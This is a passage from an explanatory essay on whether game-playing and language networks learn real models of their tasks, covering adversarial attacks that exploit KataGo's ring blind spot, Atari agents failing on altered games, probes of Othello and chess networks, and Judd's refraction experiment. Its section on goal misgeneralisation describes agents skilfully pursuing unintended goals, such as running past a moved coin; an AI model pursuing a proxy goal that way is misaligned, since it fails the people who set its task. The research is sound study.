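Wu proposed an explanation of what goes wrong inside the network in a discussion under the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network has to count its liberties, and in a convolutional network each point can only exchange messages with its neighbours. If a point receives a count of three liberties from the east and its stone touches one more, it might pass a count of four to the west. This gives the right total for any group that branches like a tree. But in a ring, the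 messages can go all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have twelve or eighteen, so the network wouldn't see a need to rescue it.

According to the essay, this explanation is probably incomplete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie on the inside. Wu replied that the position of the liberties makes no difference. When he edited a position so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring, KataGo stopped misjudging it, even if the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests. In one, they changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring but didn't change the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different evaluations.

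These edits are what-if questions in the sense of the first section. Someone who understands liberties knows that the edits don't matter. KataGo's network had learned a shortcut that matches the real liberty count as long as groups don't form large rings.

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason come up in less than 0.1 percent of ordinary games. The break-even formula from the previous section shows why training might not correct the error. Suppose the shortcut fails in every game with such a ring and a correct count never does. The correct count would improve the overall score only if it lowered accuracy in all other games by less than about 0.1 percentage points. Wu thinks a correct count would be harder to learn and would take up more of the network's capacity. The adversary changes this calculation by producing a ring in nearly every game. Even in the ten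 losses the researchers examined, it had made a ring or something close to one.

Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly right, and that he didn't know whether a transformer would have the same problem. The transformer result shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. It is still consistent with the more general idea that a network will learn a faulty way of judging groups if its training games almost never expose the fault, because that can happen to a transformer too. Tseng and colleagues add that a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid the weakness.

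The researchers consider self-play a likely cause. A program that practises against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot. Building a ring around a group that both sides evaluate as dead brings no apparent benefit, and if a ring forms by accident, both sides may fail to exploit it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs learned in a similar way and share the weakness, which fits the self-play explanation. But nobody has tested it directly by training an equally strong Go program without self-play and then attacking it.

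Limited look-ahead is the third part of the explanation. KataGo's search applies the exact rules of Go, so it predicts each move's effect on the board perfectly. With unlimited search, it would never make a mistake. But it can follow only a small fraction of possible continuations, and the network's estimates guide which ones it follows. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it.

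Wang and colleagues tested how much extra search would help KataGo in ten positions where, at 1,600 visits, it had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight. But the adversary trained against stronger search set longer traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against the weaker search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

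Researchers have found similar weaknesses in other programs. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90 percent of Go games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues had already beaten simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete with each other through self-play. Those robots were not especially skilled, but the KataGo results suggest that more skill would not have protected them. Some methods look specifically for strategies that are hard to exploit, and programs using them have beaten professional poker players and learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Both teams that attacked KataGo suggest trying such methods in Go.

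### Is KataGo superhuman?

The title of the 2023 essay implies that a program that strong amateurs can beat isn't superhuman. Some readers objected that a machine had found the trick, with a large budget and unlimited access to a copy of the program it was attacking. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that a win over Magnus Carlsen would still count if a computer had found the weakness in one of his favourite openings. One critic answered that the win would be a borderline case if the player had first queried a simulator of Carlsen millions of times.

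This objection has some force. No human champion has faced an opponent that trained against a frozen copy of them, so we don't know what weaknesses such an opponent would find. A champion would also learn from the first few defeats, whereas the frozen KataGo didn't learn between games. KataGo is still far stronger than people who play normal Go against it.

But that objection concerns how the researchers found the weakness and doesn't explain why it is so elementary. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that needs no frozen human. They call a system human-robust if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could reliably get a much better result by taking over a decision. KataGo fails this test, since an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring almost every time. Its worst play is below a novice's, even though its average play is superhuman. A champion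 may have undiscovered weaknesses too, but it is hard to imagine a champion ignoring a large group for a hundred moves while the opponent surrounds it.

A match in July 2026 gives a more recent measure of KataGo's average strength. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first of three games against the program and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site 观察者网. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers gave him these advantages because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

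Pelrine beat KataGo more than three years before Shin, whom PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls the first human to defeat it. Shin won very differently, by taking territory, avoiding fights where he could and protecting the lead that his handicap gave him. His victories are therefore little evidence of whether KataGo can still be caught by a ring, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, could beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, whereas Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win at ordinary Go.

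## What happens when the game is changed?

The attacks on KataGo changed the opponent but not the rules of Go. Researchers can also train an agent on one version of a game and test it on another without further training. If its score drops, either the new version is harder or the agent relied on something that the change removed. To rule out the first explanation, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses changes that make the game easier, or at least no harder for people.

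### Easier games and lower scores

The researchers used games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console whose games are a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. The games' code is proprietary, so the researchers altered them by overwriting values in the simulated console's memory during play. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey while monkeys attack her, and the altered version removes the monkeys.

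Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that see only the screen, after training them on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. They also analysed the scores of 128 people, each of whom practised one of 15 games for up to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The table gives average scores before and after the change for people and two of the agents. DeepMind introduced DQN in 2015, and IMPALA is a later design with a more complex network.

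| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
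| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtracted what random play earns. If S and R are the player's score and the random score in the original game, and S′ and R′ are those in the altered one, the relative change is

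[(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|.

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN's lead over random play fell from 39.6 points in the original to 5.6 in the changed version, a drop of 86 percent. By the same measure, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its lead in 10 of them.

In absolute terms, the comparison is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. DQN still outscored people in the altered Space Invaders, and in the altered Pong it lost by only slightly more than they did. The people were beginners who always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also keep learning during the test, unlike the agents, and Freeway players were told in advance, on the instruction page, that the cars would be stopped. The human averages are rough because so few people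 played each game. For the altered Frostbite, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

This may explain much of the rise in people's scores, but it doesn't explain why DQN could no longer get a chicken across a road with no moving traffic. Some drops in the agents' scores have a simpler explanation. The original Kangaroo gives points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritized this over rescuing the joey. Since the game rewards points, that was a good way to play it. When the monkeys were removed, the agents lost their source of points and had never learned another.

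### The paddle and the ball

The Pong result has a clearer cause. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The Atari opponent follows a fixed rule, moving up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its paddle is nearly always at about the same height as the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own. When the researchers made that paddle invisible but left it in play, an agent that normally won easily could not hit the ball, though the ball was still visible.

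Relying on the opponent's paddle is the same kind of mistake as forecasting traffic from a closed café. The ball's position determines where both the opponent and the agent should go, so the opponent is a good guide only while it follows the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. Researchers had used Atari Pong as a test for more than a decade, but this weakness was an unknown unknown to them until someone hid the paddle.

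Delfosse and colleagues corrected the mistake with an agent that bases its decisions on a list of named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. They deleted the distance to the opponent's paddle, so the agent had to use the ball. This fix works well once someone knows which quantity to delete.

A more general approach is to give agents the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested this with agents that see simple masks marking where objects are. One of them scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its boxer was recoloured, while a comparable agent that saw pixels fell from 99 to −1. In the altered Pong, the mask agent fell only from 19 to 12. But it scored zero in Freeway with stopped cars and in Kangaroo without monkeys, so although masks stopped colour changes from affecting it, it still depended on the game going as usual.

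An earlier program went further by learning cause-and-effect rules about objects. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained it on Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It learned rules such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, then planned backwards from the reward it wanted. They compared it with A3C, a standard agent of the time that learned which actions to take without learning such rules, and gave both the same information about objects. The scores in altered versions were:

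| Change | Program with causal rules | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 |

The rules of motion stayed the same in every version, which favours a causal model, because a program that already modelled those rules only had to make a new plan. The comparison may overstate the program's advantage, though. Kansky and colleagues report no score for A3C in the original Breakout, and A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what the Atari agents above received. It may have got some of its low scores just because it hadn't learned Breakout well.

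### When the altered game is harder

A drop in performance is much weaker evidence of a shortcut if the change takes something useful away from the player. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained agents by self-play in small poker games, then let an adversary remove some of their legal moves. The adversary learned which moves to remove in each situation but had to leave at least one. In the largest game, with 5,531 situations for the agent to tell apart, the agent's average result per hand fell from −0.09 to −0.63 when moves were removed at random and to −3.00 when the adversary chose them.

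A control experiment in a smaller poker game helps to interpret this. An ordinary agent averaged +0.05 there, and −0.58 when the restrictions appeared only in the test. Kujur then trained a new agent from scratch under the same restrictions, so earlier training in the ordinary game could not affect its play. It did even worse, averaging −2.71. One likely reason is that the opponent also learns during self-play and has time to find ways to exploit a player with missing moves. The large losses therefore show mainly that the restricted game is harder.

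The damage depended on which moves were unavailable. In a chase on a five-by-five grid, removing the move "up" everywhere made no difference, because the agent learned to go around. Removing the most important move at each position lowered the average result from +0.70 to −0.58. Training under randomly chosen restrictions didn't reliably protect poker agents. One version of this training reduced the average loss from 2.45 to 1.82, with overlapping margins of error, and another didn't help.

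A useful control for any altered game is to train a new agent on it from scratch. If that agent scores as well as the original agent did on the original game, the altered game is no harder for that kind of agent, however hard people find it.

### Keeping the skill and pursuing the wrong thing

The changes described so far mostly made agents play badly, but an agent can also keep playing skilfully towards a goal its builders didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and demonstrates it in CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

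A success rate alone can hide whether an agent has learned to look for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56 percent because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two probabilities for an agent's path τ through the game. p_agt(τ) is the path's average probability across agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) is its average probability across programs that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the altered game but p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ), so the behaviour still looks purposeful.

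In another of their games, an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless.

Such an agent understands part of its world, since its actions still take account of what happens if it jumps too late. But it is mistaken about what the reward depends on. Nothing in CoinRun training distinguished "reach the coin" from "reach the end", because both rules earned full reward in every level. A person would probably guess from other games that the coin mattered. The right guess is not even clear in a maze experiment where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red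 line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

What an agent will pursue in a new situation is partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some had one target throughout and others switched to a second target halfway. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. They gave each object a score, as chess ratings do for players, so that the chance of choosing A over B was

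1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had never required such consistent preferences. Agents often remained attracted to features of the first target after training on the second, even if the second target lacked them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the experiment with the yellow gem, so which feature an agent learns to favour may depend on the details of the task.

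Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. They fitted it to agents with one target, and it predicted the choices of agents with two. They tested one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of targets. But the result suggests that builders could foresee some failures from the training record, without having to think of each altered game.

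### Does variety produce understanding?

If a shortcut depends on something that never varies in training, the obvious remedy is to vary it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, in which a program generates new levels. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays new levels sampled from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that standard methods do significantly worse on the new levels than on the training levels in all 16 games. Agents trained on too few levels tend to memorise sequences of actions.

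Adding training levels does not help if the feature that later changes is the same in all of them. The CoinRun agent in the 2023 repetition had trained on 100,000 levels, every one with the coin on the right. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, but doing so required knowing that the coin's position mattered. That small share may have been enough because going right and going to the coin score the same in the other 98 percent, so any share above zero favours going to the coin.

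*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests that variety of this kind can do more than add to the cases an agent has memorised. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also went to coins in the other four fifths. It had never seen coins there, so it must have learned a rule that applies beyond its training cases. The maze experiments were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

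*Diversifying AI* (2023) varies the players, using a team of AlphaZero-based chess programs trained to play differently from one another. They chose different openings and pawn structures, and castled at different times. Some solved chess puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose without having trained on them, while others, and AlphaZero itself, did not solve them. The team performed better as it gained more diverse players.

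The chess result could arise because the team's varied players cover more positions between them, even if none understands chess better than a single AlphaZero does. If five players each independently missed half of the unusual positions, only about 3 percent would be missed by all five. The team would still have to recognise which player was right, and the calculation fails when players share a blind spot, as several Go programs did with rings.

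To test whether variety in training gives agents a model of how the game works or only adds cases, researchers could train one group of agents on the original game and another on many variations of it, with the same total amount of practice, and keep one kind of change out of both groups' training. In Breakout, they might vary the colours and starting positions, then test both groups with a wall in the middle of the screen. The second group should aim around the wall if variety has produced a model of how the ball moves, but should have little advantage if it has only added cases. Changing only the colours couldn't show this, because an agent can pass that test by playing exactly as before, whereas the wall requires it to play differently.

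Such experiments are becoming easier to run. *JAXtari* (2026) offers a fast set of Atari-style games that researchers can edit, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its agents on altered versions of 13 Atari games. However, Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to the published variations as these become popular. A kind of change can test understanding only as long as developers keep it out of training.

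## Can one tell by looking inside a model?

Altering a game tests a network only on changes that somebody thought of. If researchers could see how the network reaches its answers, they might be able to predict which other changes would make it fail. They can read and overwrite every number in a network while it runs, which nobody can do with a driver's brain.

Two networks with the same output can differ greatly inside. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred one network by repeatedly choosing among pictures, and the researchers trained another in the usual way to copy the result. In the bred network, changing a single number could alter one meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture. The difference matters a lot to someone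 who wants to alter the picture in this way, but not to someone who only wants to reproduce it.

### Reading a board out of a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model in a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs. The network's input represented each square as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in it indicated that there was a board.

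After a network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its preferred next move was legal 99.99 percent of the time. It can't have done this by memorising whole games, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network on the rest, the new network's error rate was only 0.02 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for the first.

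To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, they used a probe. A network works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The method has four steps:

1. Feed the network many games and record the activations of one layer after each move.
2. Label each record with the true state of every square: black, white or empty.
3. Train a small separate program, the probe, to predict these labels from the activations.
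4. Test the probe on new records, and compare it with a probe trained on a network whose numbers are random.

The comparison with a random network is needed because even a random network preserves some trace of the moves, and a powerful probe might work out the board from that trace alone. At the trained network's best layer, the probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with 26 percent for the random network.

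A probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore also intervened on the activations. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations little by little until the probe classified the disc as black. They then ran the rest of the network from the altered activations. Later layers partly restored the old board from the earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each of those layers. They then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board.

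The intervention reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both missed legal moves and wrongly included illegal ones. It worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's predictions for these hypothetical boards were mostly right, even far from its training games.

A probe can fail to find information that a network does store. In the same study, a simpler probe, which could only compute a weighted sum of the activations, always got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network didn't store the board in such a simple form. Other researchers later found that the problem was the labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which changes every turn. When the labels were changed from "black" and "white" to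 "mine" and "yours", the simple probe read the board almost perfectly.

### One model or many local rules?

Another group traced how the Othello network works out the board and found no general procedure for turning discs over. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit raises the network's estimate that B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The unit doesn't do this for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also fires wrongly in some positions, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

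The step from the board to the legal moves looks similar. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal, and the group found units in three layers that detect about three quarters of them. Their best guess was that the network had learned a large collection of local rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had a compact procedure as well.

A reader of their work doubted that a network of this type could do much better. Which discs a move turns over depends on who owned them before the move. But the network computes ownership only in its later layers, and its early layers can't use those results when they process the next move. It therefore has to estimate the whole board from the list of moves in a few steps, and many rough rules may be the best way to do that.

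The two findings are compatible. The network has a representation of the board, which affects its moves, and it seems to produce this representation with many separate rules. The interventions don't test those rules, since they overwrite the representation after the network has begun to compute it. They show only that the network handles an unusual board well once it has a representation of that board.

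The difference matters for robustness because a program that has learned the general rule for turning discs over can apply it anywhere on the board, while a network with local rules has to learn each of them from games in which its pattern occurs. Such a network would probably fail on patterns that were rare in training, as KataGo did with large rings. The group suggested checking whether the Othello network's few illegal moves occur in positions with such patterns.

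### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built like AlphaZero, provides better evidence that a network can learn a general method. The engine normally combines a network with search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. Without search, the network receives only the current position, but still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The paper investigates whether the network relies entirely on familiar patterns or also works out what will happen after its move.

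They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so one can look for signs of the rook move at h4 before White has moved the knight.

Jenner and colleagues changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected the network's choice of move. They ran the network on both versions and copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original one. If the network still found the winning move, that square's activations had not been important.

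In the tenth layer, copying the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first piece lands, had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 percent.

They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection, a single number, to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. A probe could read the player's move after next from the activations 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a random network.

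These puzzles were chosen because they are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

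### Right answers that never reach the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that this network still sometimes misses a simple checkmate. They worked out which move it would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move after an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the 8,648 ended in checkmate.

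The network was looking ahead in these positions. The earlier study's tests gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network rated its winning chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose. But 87 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had missed.

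After the adjustment, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, out of a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. A preference for safe moves is probably sensible in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes, but it does harm in puzzles, which people select because the surprising move wins. So the network had the right method for the unusual positions, but a preference learned from ordinary ones overrode it.

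In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small language model answered "yes" to every question about validity and so scored 50 percent. Internally, its preference for "yes" was stronger when "yes" was correct, and moving the threshold between the two answers raised the score to 81 percent. A tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model couldn't tell valid cases from invalid ones.

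In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found networks that had a good record of the board but still made illegal moves. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, much like the Othello network. Those with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. The researchers then tested the networks against an adversary playing White, which always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often one of the most reliable networks, trained on 16 million human games, made at least one illegal move in a game.

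| Opening moves before the test | White plays at random | White is the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from training games | 11% | under 40% |
| 20 random legal moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random legal moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random legal moves | 50% | 86% |

The rules of chess are the same in every row, so an odd opening wouldn't affect a network that applied them. Some of the other networks also became extremely unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

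Probes did not predict this. Balogh and Jelasity tried a second adversary, which chose moves that made the probe misread the board, but it was much less effective at inducing illegal moves. When it did get a network trained on a large dataset to make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe read out. They concluded that this board has little influence on the choice of move in most of their networks.

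That seems to contradict the Othello result, but the methods differ. Balogh and Jelasity took the board from the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its move. The Othello interventions began halfway through the network. A chess network may use the board in its middle layers and carry an unused copy to the last layer.

### From taxi routes to orbits

One can also test for a world model without looking inside the network. Vafa and colleagues did this with their Manhattan taxi networks by comparing pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same crossing, the network should accept the same directions from there. If they end at different crossings, some series of turns is possible from only one of them, and the network should accept that series only from there. The difference may appear only after several turns, so a test of the next turn can miss it.

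The networks did badly on these comparisons. Yet a probe could apparently read the taxi's current location from their activations, and Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful map inside one of them. Comparing routes is the more useful test for someone who has to rely on a network's directions after a road closure, because it measures what the network does.

In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues reported a similar gap in physics. They trained a network until it predicted the orbits of planets accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on them. If it had learned Newton's law, this should have been easy. But the forces it predicted didn't follow that law, and the formula that fitted them best differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

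This doesn't make the orbit predictions any worse. Kepler described the planets' orbits well decades before Newton explained them. But we need Newton's law, not just Kepler's description, to predict how a planet would move if a second star passed by. The network's accuracy on ordinary orbits is therefore little reason to trust its predictions in that case.

### Can the inside predict a failure?

Most of these studies explain failures that researchers had already seen. An internal measure would be more useful if it could identify failures under a new condition, and a few studies have tested this.

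In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Earlier research had located the activations that carry the result of comparing the price with these amounts. Huang and colleagues copied these activations from a new question into questions the model was known to answer correctly. If the answers changed as they should, the model had probably made the comparison properly for the new question, and its answer to that question was more likely to be right.

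They compared this copying test with the model's own confidence and with an ordinary probe trained to recognise right answers. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Usual questions | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.96 | 0.63 |
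| Copying test | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The ordinary probe was the best method on the usual questions but little better than guessing after the change, apparently because it had learned a shortcut of its own. Across five tasks, the copying test did best under eight of ten changes. It had no clear advantage on exam questions from many subjects, where researchers know little about how the model finds its answers. Because the test needs the new question, it can be used to flag a doubtful answer but not to predict months earlier which questions will cause trouble.

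In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how networks would handle unfamiliar data by looking inside them. They trained 270 small networks to recognise properly nested strings of brackets, such as (()). Every wrong string in training had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get a perfect score just by counting. The test strings, such as )(, had equal numbers in an impossible order. Networks that counted accepted these strings, and networks that checked the nesting rejected them.

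Using only ordinary strings, the researchers found a component in some networks that distinguished places where closing brackets had overtaken opening ones. Of the networks with two or three layers that had this component, 96 percent rejected most of the changed strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of them had no such component.

When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues scored their forecasts in the same way as Huang and colleagues, a simpler predictor that used only a network's size and training settings scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the component. For settings that the predictors had not seen before, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.73 respectively, so looking inside the network was most useful when the settings were unfamiliar.

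The component often didn't cause the behaviour it predicted. Disabling one version of it made networks check the nesting less, as expected, but disabling the other made them check it more. The component may therefore stop predicting the behaviour in networks that are trained differently. The copying test is more likely to keep working after such a change because it uses activations that help produce the answer.

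Studying a network only under normal conditions can miss mechanisms that affect how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Eighteen of the one-layer networks judged the changed strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have been relying on this rule for ordinary strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues think the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Similarly, disabling the components that determine which brackets a network uses lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on the results for changed strings.

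In both studies, the researchers chose the change first and then tested whether an internal measure could predict its effects. They knew to look for a component that tracks nesting because they had designed strings on which nesting and counting give different answers. If nobody has thought of a condition, inspecting the model would have to suggest it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this. They examined what a language model uses in a counting task and, from that, constructed a "visual illusion" that they expected to mislead the model, and it did. With KataGo, by contrast, people knew what to look for inside the network only after the adversary had found the ring.

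## Do people who know how something works cope better when it changes?

Researchers have to search a network to find out whether it has a model of its task. With people, they can more simply teach the model to one group but not another, then change the task for both. Psychologists have run experiments like this for more than a century to study transfer, which means applying what was learned in one situation to a new one.

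### Hitting a target under water

The psychologist Charles Judd described the classic example in 1908. Boys in the fifth and sixth grades threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it seems to be. One group received a full explanation of this effect, called refraction, and the other learned by trial and error. At first both groups did about equally well, since every boy had to learn to handle the dart. Judd then reduced the depth to four inches. The boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, but the others were confused and kept making large errors.

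Judd concluded that people can carry general principles from one situation to another. His contemporary Edward Thorndike held that practice in one task helps with another only if the two share elements, as multiplication includes addition. But Thorndike counted general principles among these elements, so the experiment's result is consistent with both views.

Judd's result became famous, although he documented it poorly. He did not report how many boys took part, exactly what he told them, or any of their scores. The groups were equal only in that their teachers thought them equally bright.

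In 1941, Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder set out to check the result, at first with darts. The darts tended to bounce off the water, and the boys couldn't control them. In 3,400 throws from eight feet, the boys missed a seven-inch target 1,520 times. Hendrickson and Schroeder soon switched to an air gun, which left aiming as the only real difficulty. They tested 90 boys of about 14, first with the target six inches deep and then at two inches. One group of 30 received no explanation. Group A read a short text about refraction, with a diagram. Group B read the same text with one added sentence: the deeper the water, the farther an object is from its image.

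The correction a boy needed follows from the geometry. His line of sight met the water at 51 degrees from the vertical, and under water the light travelled at about 36 degrees. If he aimed straight at the image, his shot would land too far away by

depth × (tan 51° − tan 36°) ≈ 0.5 × depth.

That comes to 3.1 inches at the first depth and 1.0 inch at the second, and a successful shot had to land within 0.7 inches of the centre. If a boy kept using the correction he learned at six inches, his shots would land about two inches short after the change.

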